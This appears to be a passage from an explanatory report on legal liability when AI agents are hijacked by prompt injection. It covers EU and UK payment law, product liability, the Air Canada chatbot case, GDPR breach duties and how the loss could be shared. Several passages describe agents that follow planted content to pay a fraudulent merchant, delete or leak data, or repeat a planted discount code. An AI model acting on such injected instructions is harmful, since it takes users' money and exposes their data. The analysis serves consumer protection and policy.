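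The EU is about to replace these rules. Under the new ones, a payment that a fraudster "initiates or changes" will count as unauthorised and the payment provider will be liable, according to the law firm Linklaters. That wording would help the user if persuading an agent counts as initiating a payment, which is not certain. The Council of the EU approved the package on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but a few days later Berryman (2026) noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the European Parliament still had to vote. The regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, an Italian news report from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, so they can't help anyone before mid-2028.

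The British government is at an earlier stage. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, HM Treasury acknowledges that the UK's payment rules predate modern AI and asks whether those on consent and liability need to change for AI agents.

### Claims against the company behind the agent

If the bank won't cover the loss, the user can try to recover it from the agent's provider. Goodwin sees the greatest legal uncertainty here, because payment law doesn't settle disputes between a user and the company that runs the agent. An American court would have to apply general principles of contract and agency law to the facts, including what the user asked for and what records exist.

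Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) lists an agent that picks a fraudulent merchant "because of manipulated online content" among the hard cases. It warns that the AI provider, payment app, bank and merchant may each describe themselves as a mere technical intermediary, with contracts that put the responsibility on someone else. It recommends keeping a record of the user's instruction, the permissions in force and the information the agent relied on. In the subscription example, this record would show the planted text. But the provider would hold the record, so a user without access to it might struggle to prove that an attack had happened.

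Visa now requires companies that offer agentic payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user has set and keep records, according to Goodwin, which should produce better evidence. But Visa's rules of October 2026 contain no separate procedure for disputes about agents, according to Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants. Chargeflow also reports that a proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would cover consumer contracts that AI agents make. It would require settings that let consumers control the agent, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

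In the UK, a customer can complain that the agent's provider performed its service badly. Coyle notes that the usual remedies are to repair the service, perform it again or reduce the price. A discount on a monthly subscription would rarely cover a stolen payment.

#### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof that they were careless. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because an outsider exploited the defect. These rules could help some victims of prompt injection, but Coyle points out that they don't cover purely financial loss, so the user in the subscription example can't use them to recover the $400.

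A user whose agent deleted the family's photos would have a better case, because the directive covers the destruction of data that isn't used for work. Leaking the photos would not be enough on its own. The user would also have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Developers could point to their public statements that no agent is immune, but a court might not accept that as an excuse for a weakness that other products had already fixed.

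#### What a chatbot tells customers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot's answers. The case involved a chatbot error, not an attack. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

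The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would help an innocent customer who relied on a false discount code that an attacker had planted in a company's forum, as in De Ceukelaire's test. It would not help the customer who got a car dealer's chatbot to offer a Tahoe for one dollar, because that customer knew the offer wasn't genuine.

### When the attacker takes data

When an attacker steals emails rather than money, the victim has no payment to reverse. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides how to use the data must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. When staff use an assistant for work, the employer is normally the organisation responsible for these reports. An AI developer that only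 processes data for the employer must tell the employer about the breach, and the employer then reports it.

American states have their own notification laws, which is why Meta wrote to officials in Maine and Nebraska after the Instagram takeovers. Notification lets people change their passwords and watch for fraud, but it doesn't compensate them. European law lets victims claim compensation from an organisation that broke the data protection rules. They have to prove both that it broke the rules and that they suffered damage, and a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the organisation's security was inadequate.

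Security rules for AI can help show what adequate protection would have been. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. A personal shopping assistant would not usually count as high-risk. The European standards body ETSI has published a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, which lists indirect prompt injection as a risk. The standard is voluntary, but a victim's lawyer could point to it as evidence of good practice. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry into AI companies' safety incidents concerns consumer protection and does not determine who repays an individual victim.

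### Where the loss should fall

The argument for making developers and operators bear the loss is that they control the design. They decide whether an agent can pay a new recipient without asking, and they can compare thousands of attacks, while a user sees one at most. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) argued in testimony about ordinary payment fraud that institutions do more to protect consumers when they share the losses. The same incentive would apply to an AI company that had to pay for each hijacked transfer. Users can do little by comparison, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a dangerous command.

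Banks have reason to resist covering these losses by default. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, warns that they may end up covering the losses from AI agents' mistakes without intending to. In a paper, the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American banks, sees an "uncertain application" of existing consumer protections to agents, although its summary of the paper does not call for immediate new regulation.

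Users choose which accounts to connect, and some will switch off approval requests to save time. Ashfords argues that making providers pay for every unexpected result could make useful automation uneconomic. Goodwin expects some customers to blame an agent's error when they simply regret a purchase. These are good reasons for users to bear the loss when an agent books a hotel they dislike. They are weaker in a case of prompt injection, where the user made a harmless request and could not see the injected instruction.

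A sensible way to divide the loss would be to treat the hijacked payment like one made with a stolen card. The bank would refund the user, minus a small fixed amount, then recover the money from the agent's provider, as it already can from a payment initiation service in the EU. The user would bear the full loss only if they had approved a request that accurately showed the recipient and the amount. The provider would have to keep records that the bank could check. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could plant the instruction, receive the $400 under another name and also claim the refund.
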